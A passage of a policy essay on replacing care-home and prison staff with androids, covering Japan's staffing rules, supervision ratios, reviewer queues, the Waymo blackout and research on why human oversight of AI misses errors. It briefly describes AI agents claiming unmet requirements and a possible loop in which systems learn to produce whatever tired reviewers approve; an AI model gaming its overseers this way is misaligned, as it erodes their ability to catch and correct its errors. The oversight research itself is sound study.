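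The written conditions for using the rule are strict. The ministry's March 2024 notice to local governments requires a home to install in every room a sensor that alerts staff when a resident leaves the bed or is about to. All care workers on a shift must use headsets or a similar messaging tool, and the home must use software to keep its care records. Residents or their families must consent to the sensors and can have them switched off.

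A committee that includes front-line care workers as well as managers then oversees a trial of at least three months. The home has to keep to normal staffing throughout, so some staff wait in the building without working while their colleagues try to manage without them. The waiting staff can help if something goes wrong.

The committee also has to arrange safety measures, which a summary that the city of Toyonaka published groups under five headings:

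- **Rest.** Staff must get proper breaks, and the committee looks for stress and for hours of the day when the workload is too heavy.
- **Emergencies.** The home names people who can come in at short notice, within about 30 minutes.
- **Equipment.** Staff check the devices at set times, and the manufacturers inspect them regularly.
- **Training.** Staff learn to use the devices and study accidents and near misses.
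- **Visits.** Staff still go in person to the rooms of residents who need it.

The home compares four results before and after the trial. The share of working time that staff spend on direct care must rise, and both total working hours and overtime must fall. Neither residents' wellbeing nor the psychological strain on staff may get worse. Under an earlier draft, a home would have failed only for a "marked" deterioration in satisfaction or strain, but the final version doesn't allow any. A home that passes may not reduce staffing below the level it tested. It must repeat the measurements every year, and its committee must keep meeting every three months.

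A home can pass these tests while giving residents less direct care, because the share of staff time spent on direct care can rise while total staff time falls. Suppose that 30 workers spend half their time on direct care, which amounts to 15 full-time workers. After the change, 27 workers spend 52% of their time on it. The home passes, but residents now get the direct care of only about 14 full-time workers, roughly 6% less than before. The 27 workers would have to spend almost 56% of their time on direct care to provide as much as before. A better test would measure minutes of direct care per resident.

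The rule also measures wellbeing with the WHO-5, a five-question survey that some residents with dementia will struggle to answer. Scores in a small home vary by chance, so a good home could fail while a worse one passes. None of the four results covers pressure ulcers or restraint, although the committee reviews accidents. Staff may also cope better when they know colleagues are on standby down the corridor than they will once those colleagues have gone. Even so, few employers test a staff cut this carefully before making it, and the standby arrangement in particular would be worth copying in any trial of androids.

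Take-up of the 0.9 rule has probably been limited. For October 2025, only 513 homes, or about 8%, claimed the bonus for using the same set of devices and showing results. Most homes using the 0.9 rule are presumably in this group, but a home can earn the bonus without cutting staff. A smaller bonus, which requires only one type of device, went to 31% of homes. Many homes evidently want the technology and the extra money without the full programme.

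The next regular revision of Japan's care fees is due in fiscal 2027. In 2023, members of the deregulation panel called for the 0.9 rule to cover special nursing homes and for a lower minimum. The ministry's advisers wanted separate trials for each type of home first, because residents' needs differ. In July 2026, a paper for the ministry's fee committee put looser staffing standards on the agenda together with the problems of mountainous and depopulating areas. That is a different argument from the one behind the 0.9 rule, because a village that has run out of care workers may need an exemption, but its shortage doesn't show that residents can manage with fewer staff.

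### Robots and jobs in Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) found that nursing homes with robots employed more people than homes without them, based on a 2017 survey of 857 homes in Japan. About 26% of the homes had robots. Most of these were monitoring devices that report when a resident has left the bed or fallen, and others helped staff to lift people or helped residents to move about.

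Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and to have a personnel manager, so simply comparing them with homes that have no robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used subsidies as an "instrument", something that affects whether a home buys robots but should have no other effect on its staffing. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The most generous prefecture planned to subsidise slightly more than one robot per nursing home, and some planned to subsidise none. These differences seem to have had little to do with local staff shortages. If staffing also differs between homes in generous and less generous prefectures, the robots are the likely cause.

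By this method, having robots raised the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. All the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total hours of care may not have changed. The method also fails if prefectures keen on robots helped their homes in other ways. The study adjusts for subsidies for recruiting staff, but it cannot rule out every such difference.

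These findings tell us very little about androids. A bed sensor gives a care worker information but she still has to help the resident, whereas an android that can lift, wash and feed a resident does her job. The homes were also non-profits subject to the one-to-three minimum, so they could not legally have replaced most of their staff. The findings are therefore not evidence that care workers' jobs are safe from androids, but they do suggest that machines which take over the heavy parts of a job can make people more willing to stay in it.

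Later surveys gave similar results on quality. Eggleston and colleagues describe a 2025 study by three of them, which used data from 2020 to 2022. Residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. But the study found only a correlation, and well-managed homes may be quicker to buy robots.

### What people add, and what they do badly

The strongest argument for androids is that there may not be enough people to do the work. Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The ministry forecasts that special nursing homes will need to look after 790,000 people that year, up from 640,000 in 2023. The government is trying to make the work more attractive. A ministry paper of January 2026 sets out a pay rise of 10,000 yen a month for care staff, plus 7,000 yen for care workers whose employers work on productivity or cooperate with other providers.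 Still, a legal minimum of one staff member to three residents doesn't help someone on a waiting list, whose only alternative to an android may be care from an exhausted daughter.

Human staff also do harm. In the Australian records, staff had restrained 38% of the residents who showed difficult behaviour, and the South Korean figures are worse. People get tired, lose their tempers and skip the last round of the night. An android doesn't lose its temper, and it can record what it does. An owner who compares androids with an ideal nurse will reject machines that would have given residents better care than they get now.

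However, care workers also do much that isn't in their job descriptions. While changing the sheets, a worker may see a bruise, smell an infection or hear that a resident's son has stopped calling, none of which a bed sensor detects. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. Fewer visits let residents sleep, but also give staff fewer chances to notice other problems. The Japanese rule addresses this by keeping visits for residents who need them, which requires someone to identify those residents first.

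An android with cameras, a sense of touch and a record of every meal might one day spot an infection before a hurried nurse would. The need for company is a more durable reason to have human staff. A resident with no family may talk to nobody except the staff, and many people want at least some of that conversation to be with someone who will also die one day. Nursing staff seem to make a similar distinction, since research that Eggleston and colleagues review found them more open to robots for heavy or indirect tasks than for bathing, feeding and emotional support. But staff also have jobs to protect, and a resident who hates having strangers wash him may prefer a robot.

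Androids will give human staff more time to keep people company only if the owner keeps those staff. The law will have to require this, because an owner who has just paid for androids will want to recover the cost by spending less on wages. A minimum for human staff should count only humans. If an android counted as even half a care worker, the owner could meet the minimum with androids alone.

### Staffing the imagined city

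The imagined city has about 417 human care staff for 10,000 residents. Suppose its homes have 90 residents each and every employee works 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 employees, even if nobody is ever ill or on holiday.

| Home with 90 residents | Human care staff employed | Residents per staff member | Average number on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
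| Average special nursing home, older type | 41 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Japanese minimum | 30 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Minimum under the 0.9 rule | 27 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Imagined city | 3.75 | 24 | 0.9 |

The city's homes would have no human staff in the building for part of every week, so a resident who wanted to speak to one at 3 a.m. often couldn't. Its prisons would have about 20 of their 83 officers on duty at a time for 2,000 prisoners, or one for every 100.

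Nobody has tried caring for 90 residents with 3.75 people and androids doing the physical work, so no study shows whether 3.75 is too few. The Japanese evidence covers a staff cut of about a tenth. An owner who went from 30 people to 3.75 in steps of that size, with a three-month trial for each, would need about 20 trials and at least five years. That seems a reasonable pace. The owner would probably find out along the way which number is too low, while there were still enough staff to reverse the last cut.

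Until someone has run such trials, the safest starting point is the lowest level that a government has already accepted. Japan's night rule for special nursing homes requires two people on duty at all times in a home with more than 60 residents, even if every bed has a sensor. The city would need about 933 care staff, more than twice as many as it has, to keep two people on duty day and night in each of its about 111 homes.

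## How many machines one person can supervise

If the imagined city hired enough people to keep two on duty in every care home, each home would have about 71 androids, or 36 for each person on duty. Whether two people could supervise that many depends on how often the androids need help and how long each problem takes to resolve. The headcount ratio of 19 androids per human employee doesn't measure either of these.

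### Why the headcount ratio misleads

One AI model may run 200 bodies. The owner of the city's homes and prisons could therefore report 9,500 machine staff by counting bodies, or 48 by counting models. The headcount ratio would be 19 by the first count and 0.1 by the second, though residents would notice no difference.

Counting one machine per job gives 19, but 200 machines running the same model are in some ways more like one employee than 200, because they may all make the same mistake, such as taking a stroke for tiredness. They may also all call for help at once if something happens that the model handles badly.

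The number of people in the ratio can also be misleading, because employees are not all at work at the same time. News coverage of Waymo, Google's robotaxi subsidiary, has already confused the number on duty with the number employed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants, who work in operations centres and give the driverless cars advice on request, were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* both reported that Waymo employed 70. It must employ far more, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 employees, or about five after allowing for holidays, sickness and training. On that basis, 70 people on duty means roughly 350 on the payroll.

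### The imagined city's arithmetic

The same rule leaves 100 of the city's 500 human employees on duty at any moment. The androids don't take holidays, but some will be charging or under repair. If 80% of the androids are available, 7,600 are at work, or 76 for each human on duty.

That ratio assumes that all 100 humans do nothing but supervise. If half of them review the androids' decisions and the other half work with residents and prisoners, the supervision ratio is 152 to one, and each person in the second group has 240 people to look after.

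Suppose that each working android refers one decision to a human every eight hours. The 50 reviewers then receive 950 decisions an hour, or 19 each, which leaves about three minutes per decision. That is enough time to agree that a resident can skip her bath today, but not to decide whether to sedate her, if the reviewer is supposed to read her notes, watch the footage and talk to her. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the reviewers can do 250 an hour, and 74% of the decisions don't get one.

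Reviewing all of them would take 190 reviewers on duty and 950 on the payroll. The city would need almost twice its present human workforce just to check the androids, not counting staff to sit with residents.

Breaks leave even less time for each decision. Interiano (2026) told US senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks must leave their workstations completely during breaks. In its own reply, May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, said that someone on a shift from 9.45 a.m. to 6 p.m. works for 6 hours and 55 minutes. With breaks like these, only about 42 of the city's 50 reviewers would be at their desks, and each decision would get little more than two and a half minutes.

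The weakest assumption here is that each android refers a decision every eight hours. That produces 22,800 referrals a day, or almost two for every person in care or custody. This seems high for a quiet care home, where most residents have the same routine every day, though it could be low for a prison wing with frequent fights. If each android referred a decision only once every 30 hours or so, the 50 reviewers could just about spend 12 minutes on each referral. Whether a ratio of 152 androids to one reviewer is safe therefore depends on how often the androids refer decisions.

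### Fan-out

Roboticists have a name for the limit on how many machines one person can handle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, describe fan-out as the number of robots that a human can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time it then needs from a person) + 1

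If a robot works alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12. While the first robot works alone, the person can attend to 11 others for five minutes each before the first needs help again.

An android in the imagined city runs for 468 minutes and then needs a 12-minute review, which makes up the eight hours. One person can therefore attend to 40 androids, a number called the fan-out, but each reviewer has almost four times that many.

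The formula is optimistic because it assumes that no two machines need attention at once, that the supervisor never rests and that switching between machines takes no time. If she needs one minute to work out what is going on each time she switches, the five minutes become six and the fan-out drops from 12 to 10.

The formula also counts an android that sends no requests as running well unattended, even if it has overlooked a resident's broken hip. An owner can therefore raise the fan-out by buying androids that need less help or, dishonestly, by setting them to request less help than they need, and the figures would look the same either way.

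Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one number for everyone because so much depends on the task, the interface and the machines. Even so, a figure of 100 has circulated for some years. It comes from a field exercise funded by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, in which one person supervised a mixed swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) analysed the exercise. IEEE Spectrum reported that in a particularly hard multi-day urban exercise, the commanders had more work than they could handle only 3% of the time.

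This was an impressive result, but the commanders had an easier job than supervising 100 independent vehicles. Oregon State University explains that they chose "plays", or ready-made group manoeuvres, and did not drive each vehicle, so one person was in effect supervising a single plan. A swarm can also lose a few drones and keep working. A reviewer in a care home has 152 androids looking after different people with different problems, and she can't send all of them the same play.

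The 3% figure also needs careful interpretation, since it would come to about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time. Waiting that long is far more dangerous for a choking resident than for a drone, which can hover. Julie Adams, who led the research, called it a first step and not a final solution, according to The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

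Hunt and colleagues tested what happens when the number of machines changes, which matters more on an ordinary shift. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload. For 16 of the viewers, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. The other 18 viewers saw between 8 and 24 drones, with bigger changes between clips. They were less accurate when the number rose by eight than when it stayed the same, and more accurate when it fell by eight.

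When a clip contained slightly fewer drones than the one before, viewers tended to rate it as equally or more demanding. A supervisor who has just had a difficult half hour may therefore still feel the strain after the alarms have stopped.

Naming the colour of a missing drone is very different from deciding whether to restrain someone, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could spot the missing drone anyway. The sample is also small. But large jumps in the number of androids per reviewer would be routine in the imagined city. If a reviewer covers for a colleague at lunch, her load immediately rises from 152 androids to 304. Spreading the colleague's androids over the other 49 reviewers would give each of them only about three more.

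### Waiting for a reviewer

Even a city with enough reviewers on average would have queues, because androids wouldn't refer their decisions at neat intervals. Queueing theory gives a formula for one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary in length:

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

With 12-minute reviews, the average wait is 48 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 228 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. The wait rises sharply because she can catch up only in her spare time. At 80% she has 12 spare minutes an hour to work through a backlog, and at 95% she has three.

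The table applies this to the city's 950 decisions an hour, with a separate queue for each reviewer.

| Share of time busy | Decisions per reviewer per hour | Average wait | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 12 minutes | 380 | 1,900 |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes | 238 | 1,190 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 108 minutes | 212 | 1,060 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 228 minutes | 200 | 1,000 |
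| 100% | 5 | Grows without limit | 190 | 950 |

The bottom row shows the 190 reviewers from the earlier calculation. They have just enough hours for the work and no slack, so with random arrivals the queue would keep growing. A consultant who found reviewers idle for a fifth of their shift might recommend cutting their number, but the wait would then rise sharply.

The formula overstates the problem in two ways. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the waits would be half as long. And if the 200 reviewers in the 95% row shared a single queue, the average wait would drop from almost four hours to about half a minute, because one of them would nearly always be about to finish. Waymo's agents work this way, returning to a general pool after each request instead of watching particular cars.

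With a shared queue, the reviewer is usually a stranger. This makes little difference when deciding whether a lane is blocked. But when the decision is whether an android should restrain a man who is shouting, a nurse who knows him may realise that he shouts every evening and calms down when someone puts the radio on. One compromise would be to have groups of ten reviewers share the work of a few homes. The reviewers would then have a chance to get to know the residents, and the average wait would be about 20 minutes if they were busy 95% of the time.

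Sharing does not help a city that has too few reviewers. If 50 reviewers receive 950 decisions an hour, the backlog grows by 700 an hour. After one eight-hour shift it reaches 5,600, which would take all 50 reviewers more than 22 hours to clear if the androids referred no new decisions.

### What the machine does in the meantime

A machine that has to queue for human help, even briefly, must do something while it waits. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked what a driverless car would do. It might keep driving safely, get itself to a safe place, or pause where it is. Aurora says a missing reply should not affect the safety of its trucks, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

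An android in a care home cannot always pause safely. If it pauses while lifting a resident out of bed, she is left hanging in the air, so it has to finish the lift or put her back. If it pauses in a doorway, it may block the nurse who is coming to help. The safe action depends on the task, so someone has to work it out for each task beforehand.

Decisions are trickier than tasks because waiting often amounts to a decision. If an android asks to extend a prisoner's isolation and nobody answers for four hours, the prisoner must either stay in isolation or leave it in the meantime. If isolation continues by default, a shortage of reviewers keeps people in isolation, and the prison service saves money by making the shortage worse. If it ends by default, the prison service has a reason to hire enough reviewers, though some dangerous prisoners will get out of isolation early. For a prisoner already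 confined on a human's order, ending isolation by default seems the better rule unless there is a specific and recent threat.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before they proceed. The outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but many cars stood in the road while they waited for confirmation.

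A Waymo director told San Francisco's supervisors that the cars coped early in the power outage but that requests mounted as it went on into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), but ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* gives almost 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A car that stopped twice would count twice, so the number of cars may be lower.

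In at least 63 cases, people had to go out and retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KQED reported that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the number Waymo had set up for emergency services. At a hearing in January, before these details came out, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

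The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so it would not have predicted this. The cars had the same software and met the same problem on the same evening, so their requests came together. A care home's androids would have this weakness too. If a power cut or a fire alarm led each of the city's 7,600 working androids to refer a decision at the same time, the 50 reviewers would need 30 hours to get through them, and even 190 reviewers would need eight.

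Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy includes better training for the people on its emergency line and more staff for major incidents, though it gave the supervisors no numbers. The main technical change is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests.

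That is probably right for a junction, where a stationary car is a hazard and the rule for a dark traffic signal is simple. It would be a worrying precedent for a prison. The owner of a prison with a long queue of isolation decisions could clear it from the figures overnight by letting the androids isolate people without referral, even though those decisions would still need judgement.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do, according to its reply to Markey. A care home can't temporarily reduce its number of residents. It can postpone baths and laundry, but that hardly reduces its supervisors' workload, because the androids refer few decisions about laundry to them.

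### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants on duty in February 2026, or 43 cars for each assistant. This is the closest real supervision ratio for a large fleet of autonomous machines that deal with the public. The comparison needs several corrections before it can show whether the imagined city's much higher ratio, 152, is reckless.

Counting the whole fleet overstates the ratio of cars to assistants, because many of the cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any given time. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 for each assistant. The figure varies with the time of day and the actual average speed, which could easily shift it by a third.

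Waymo's cars also depend on people other than the 70 assistants. Jalopnik puts the staff of each depot at about 70, and Waymo has roadside crews as well. These workers can't answer a car's request, but they do much of what a driver would otherwise do, such as noticing that someone has been sick on the back seat.

Most importantly, the questions Waymo's assistants get take much less time to answer. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The company provides about 2,400 rides an hour, so even if all 70 assistants were busy every minute, they would have less than two minutes for each ride. The ratio works on most days because the cars need so little help, so a home whose androids need 12 minutes of a clinician's time can't use it.

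The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). With the 70 assistants counted in February, that would be about 60 cars per assistant, but the count may be out of date because Waymo expects its staffing to change as its cars need less help.

Outsiders can't check how hard remote assistants work because the companies keep the frequency of requests secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven driverless-vehicle companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene and that no federal standards govern these operations. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the published letters support the finding about disclosure. Waymo and May Mobility both describe the figure as confidential business information.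 Motional discloses only what its requests are about. Unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, which suggests progress with obstacles, but the total number of interactions could still have risen.

Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't material to how well its system performs, since most turn out to need no answer. That is a reasonable point about the cars' skill but a poor reason to keep the staff's workload secret, because a request that resolves itself on a quiet day may still join the queue in a blackout. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential. It declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio at a hearing, although two weeks earlier it had published the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty, from which anyone could calculate it. The supervisors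 also needed to know how many assistants were free to help, and how many cars were moving, on the night of the blackout.

Regulators can limit waiting times without knowing how many machines one person can supervise. From July 2026, California law requires driverless-car companies to staff a phone line on which emergency services can reach a human within 30 seconds, KQED reported. To meet that limit, a company has to keep some staff free to answer, however good its cars are. The law covers calls from firefighters and paramedics, not requests from the cars, but a limit on waiting time would suit care homes and prisons better than a fixed number of machines per person. These institutions would need more supervisors if their androids began to need more help, and fewer if the androids improved.

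A waiting limit alone would reward reviewers who approve everything in ten seconds and androids that never refer anything. An inspector would also need to know how many decisions each android refers and how many minutes a human spends reviewing each decision. With those two numbers, she could work out whether 152 androids per reviewer left enough time for a proper review.

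## Whether human review catches machine errors

Even if the imagined city hires enough reviewers to spend 12 minutes on every decision an android refers to them, some wrong decisions will still get through. A reviewer who has time to look for an error may not look, or may not recognise it.

### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Say an android recommends a sedative for an agitated resident. His chart shows that he hasn't passed urine since the morning, which could explain the agitation, but the recommendation is clear and well written, so the nurse signs it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its answer before forming their own.

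People are also bad at watching for rare events. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each decision gets through 40 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees an error about once every 25 shifts, or every five working weeks. The city's androids refer 22,800 decisions a day, so about 23 would be wrong each day at that rate.

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a person may do worse with a good AI than with a mediocre one.

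Approval fatigue occurs when software asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. A nurse who has just approved 20 requests to move a bath to the afternoon expects another trivial one, and she may not notice that the next request, which looks the same on her screen, is to raise a resident's dose.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Automation leaves the human operator to step in when the machine fails, but takes away the routine work that kept her skills and knowledge of the situation current. When the androids in a care home stop working, a care worker who hasn't lifted a resident for two years will have to lift several in one night.

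### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Lawmakers tend to respond to worries about machine decisions by requiring human oversight. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm. If people can't reliably catch a system's errors, the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, and an agency adopts a system it should have rejected. The rule also shifts blame for the resulting harm towards the overseer.

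Green's argument depends on whether review fails, which experiments can test. It also depends on whether the promise of review leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise refuse, and there is little evidence on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. Organisations rely heavily on human checks, but they might have deployed the same systems without any.

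In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) concluded that humans are unreliable monitors, so lawmakers should rely on them only where someone has shown that their oversight prevents harm in the specific case.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger tests of human review. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

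One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

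The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but its bias still influenced their decisions. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. A benefit office could therefore cite a high override rate as proof that its staff think for themselves, even while the AI's bias was affecting their decisions.

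The stakes were only a few euros, and a caseworker who meets claimants in person might behave differently. But HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment with simulated AI advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Commission's experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

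### People who check AI agents

An agent's work is harder to check than a single recommendation, because the error may lie in any of dozens of steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that passed the checks. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity.

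People readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed faults that caused no check to fail, and felt highly confident even when they missed them. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of the fault but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that the AI's success had made them less attentive: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

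Many errors in care give no obvious sign that something is wrong. A fall sets off an alarm, but a resident who gets slightly too much sedative every evening just seems calm. A reviewer who checks whether the ward is quiet would mistake the harm for a good result.

A clearer display may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

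The researchers then built a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. In the final study, people found errors faster with this display, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one. Their confidence in those mistaken approvals rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that rise is very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it.

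Experienced people take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is often sensible for software that someone can repair later. It would be riskier for a nurse to treat a completed checklist as proof that a resident is well.

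The amount of review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other needed 39.2%, presumably because the second system's doubtful cases were harder to pick out. A city that chose its androids on accuracy alone could need about a third more reviewers.

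### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi take Bainbridge's point further. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, which means that it argues a case from other people's research and reports no new experiment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent does the work, and a person approves it.
2. Approving gives the person little practice at the work itself, so her judgement and attention decline.
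3. She relies increasingly on surface signs, such as a fluent explanation, and approves more on trust.
4. Developers use approvals to train and evaluate their systems, so the systems come to produce whatever tired people approve.

The last step is the most original and has the least evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a potential one. It could arise without bad intent. If a manufacturer retrained its androids on nurses' approvals, the androids' requests could become shorter, smoother and more confident without becoming more correct.

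One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Only studies that follow people over time can show lasting damage, and the best of these concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

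Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, which was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

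A drop of a fifth within months would be alarming if the tool caused it. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that a before-and-after comparison over such short periods could also reflect seasonal variation or other changes in the patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were rare in both periods.

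A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients and other factors. The results are consistent with a modest decline among the experienced doctors, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate.

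Both studies could be right, because the Polish figure includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, found that AI mainly helped doctors detect very small growths. If doctors had stopped looking hard for those, the drop in detection would appear only in the Polish figure.

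Training with AI may even improve doctors' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with an AI tool later performed better, though such a small sample is weak evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's result a reassuring signal.

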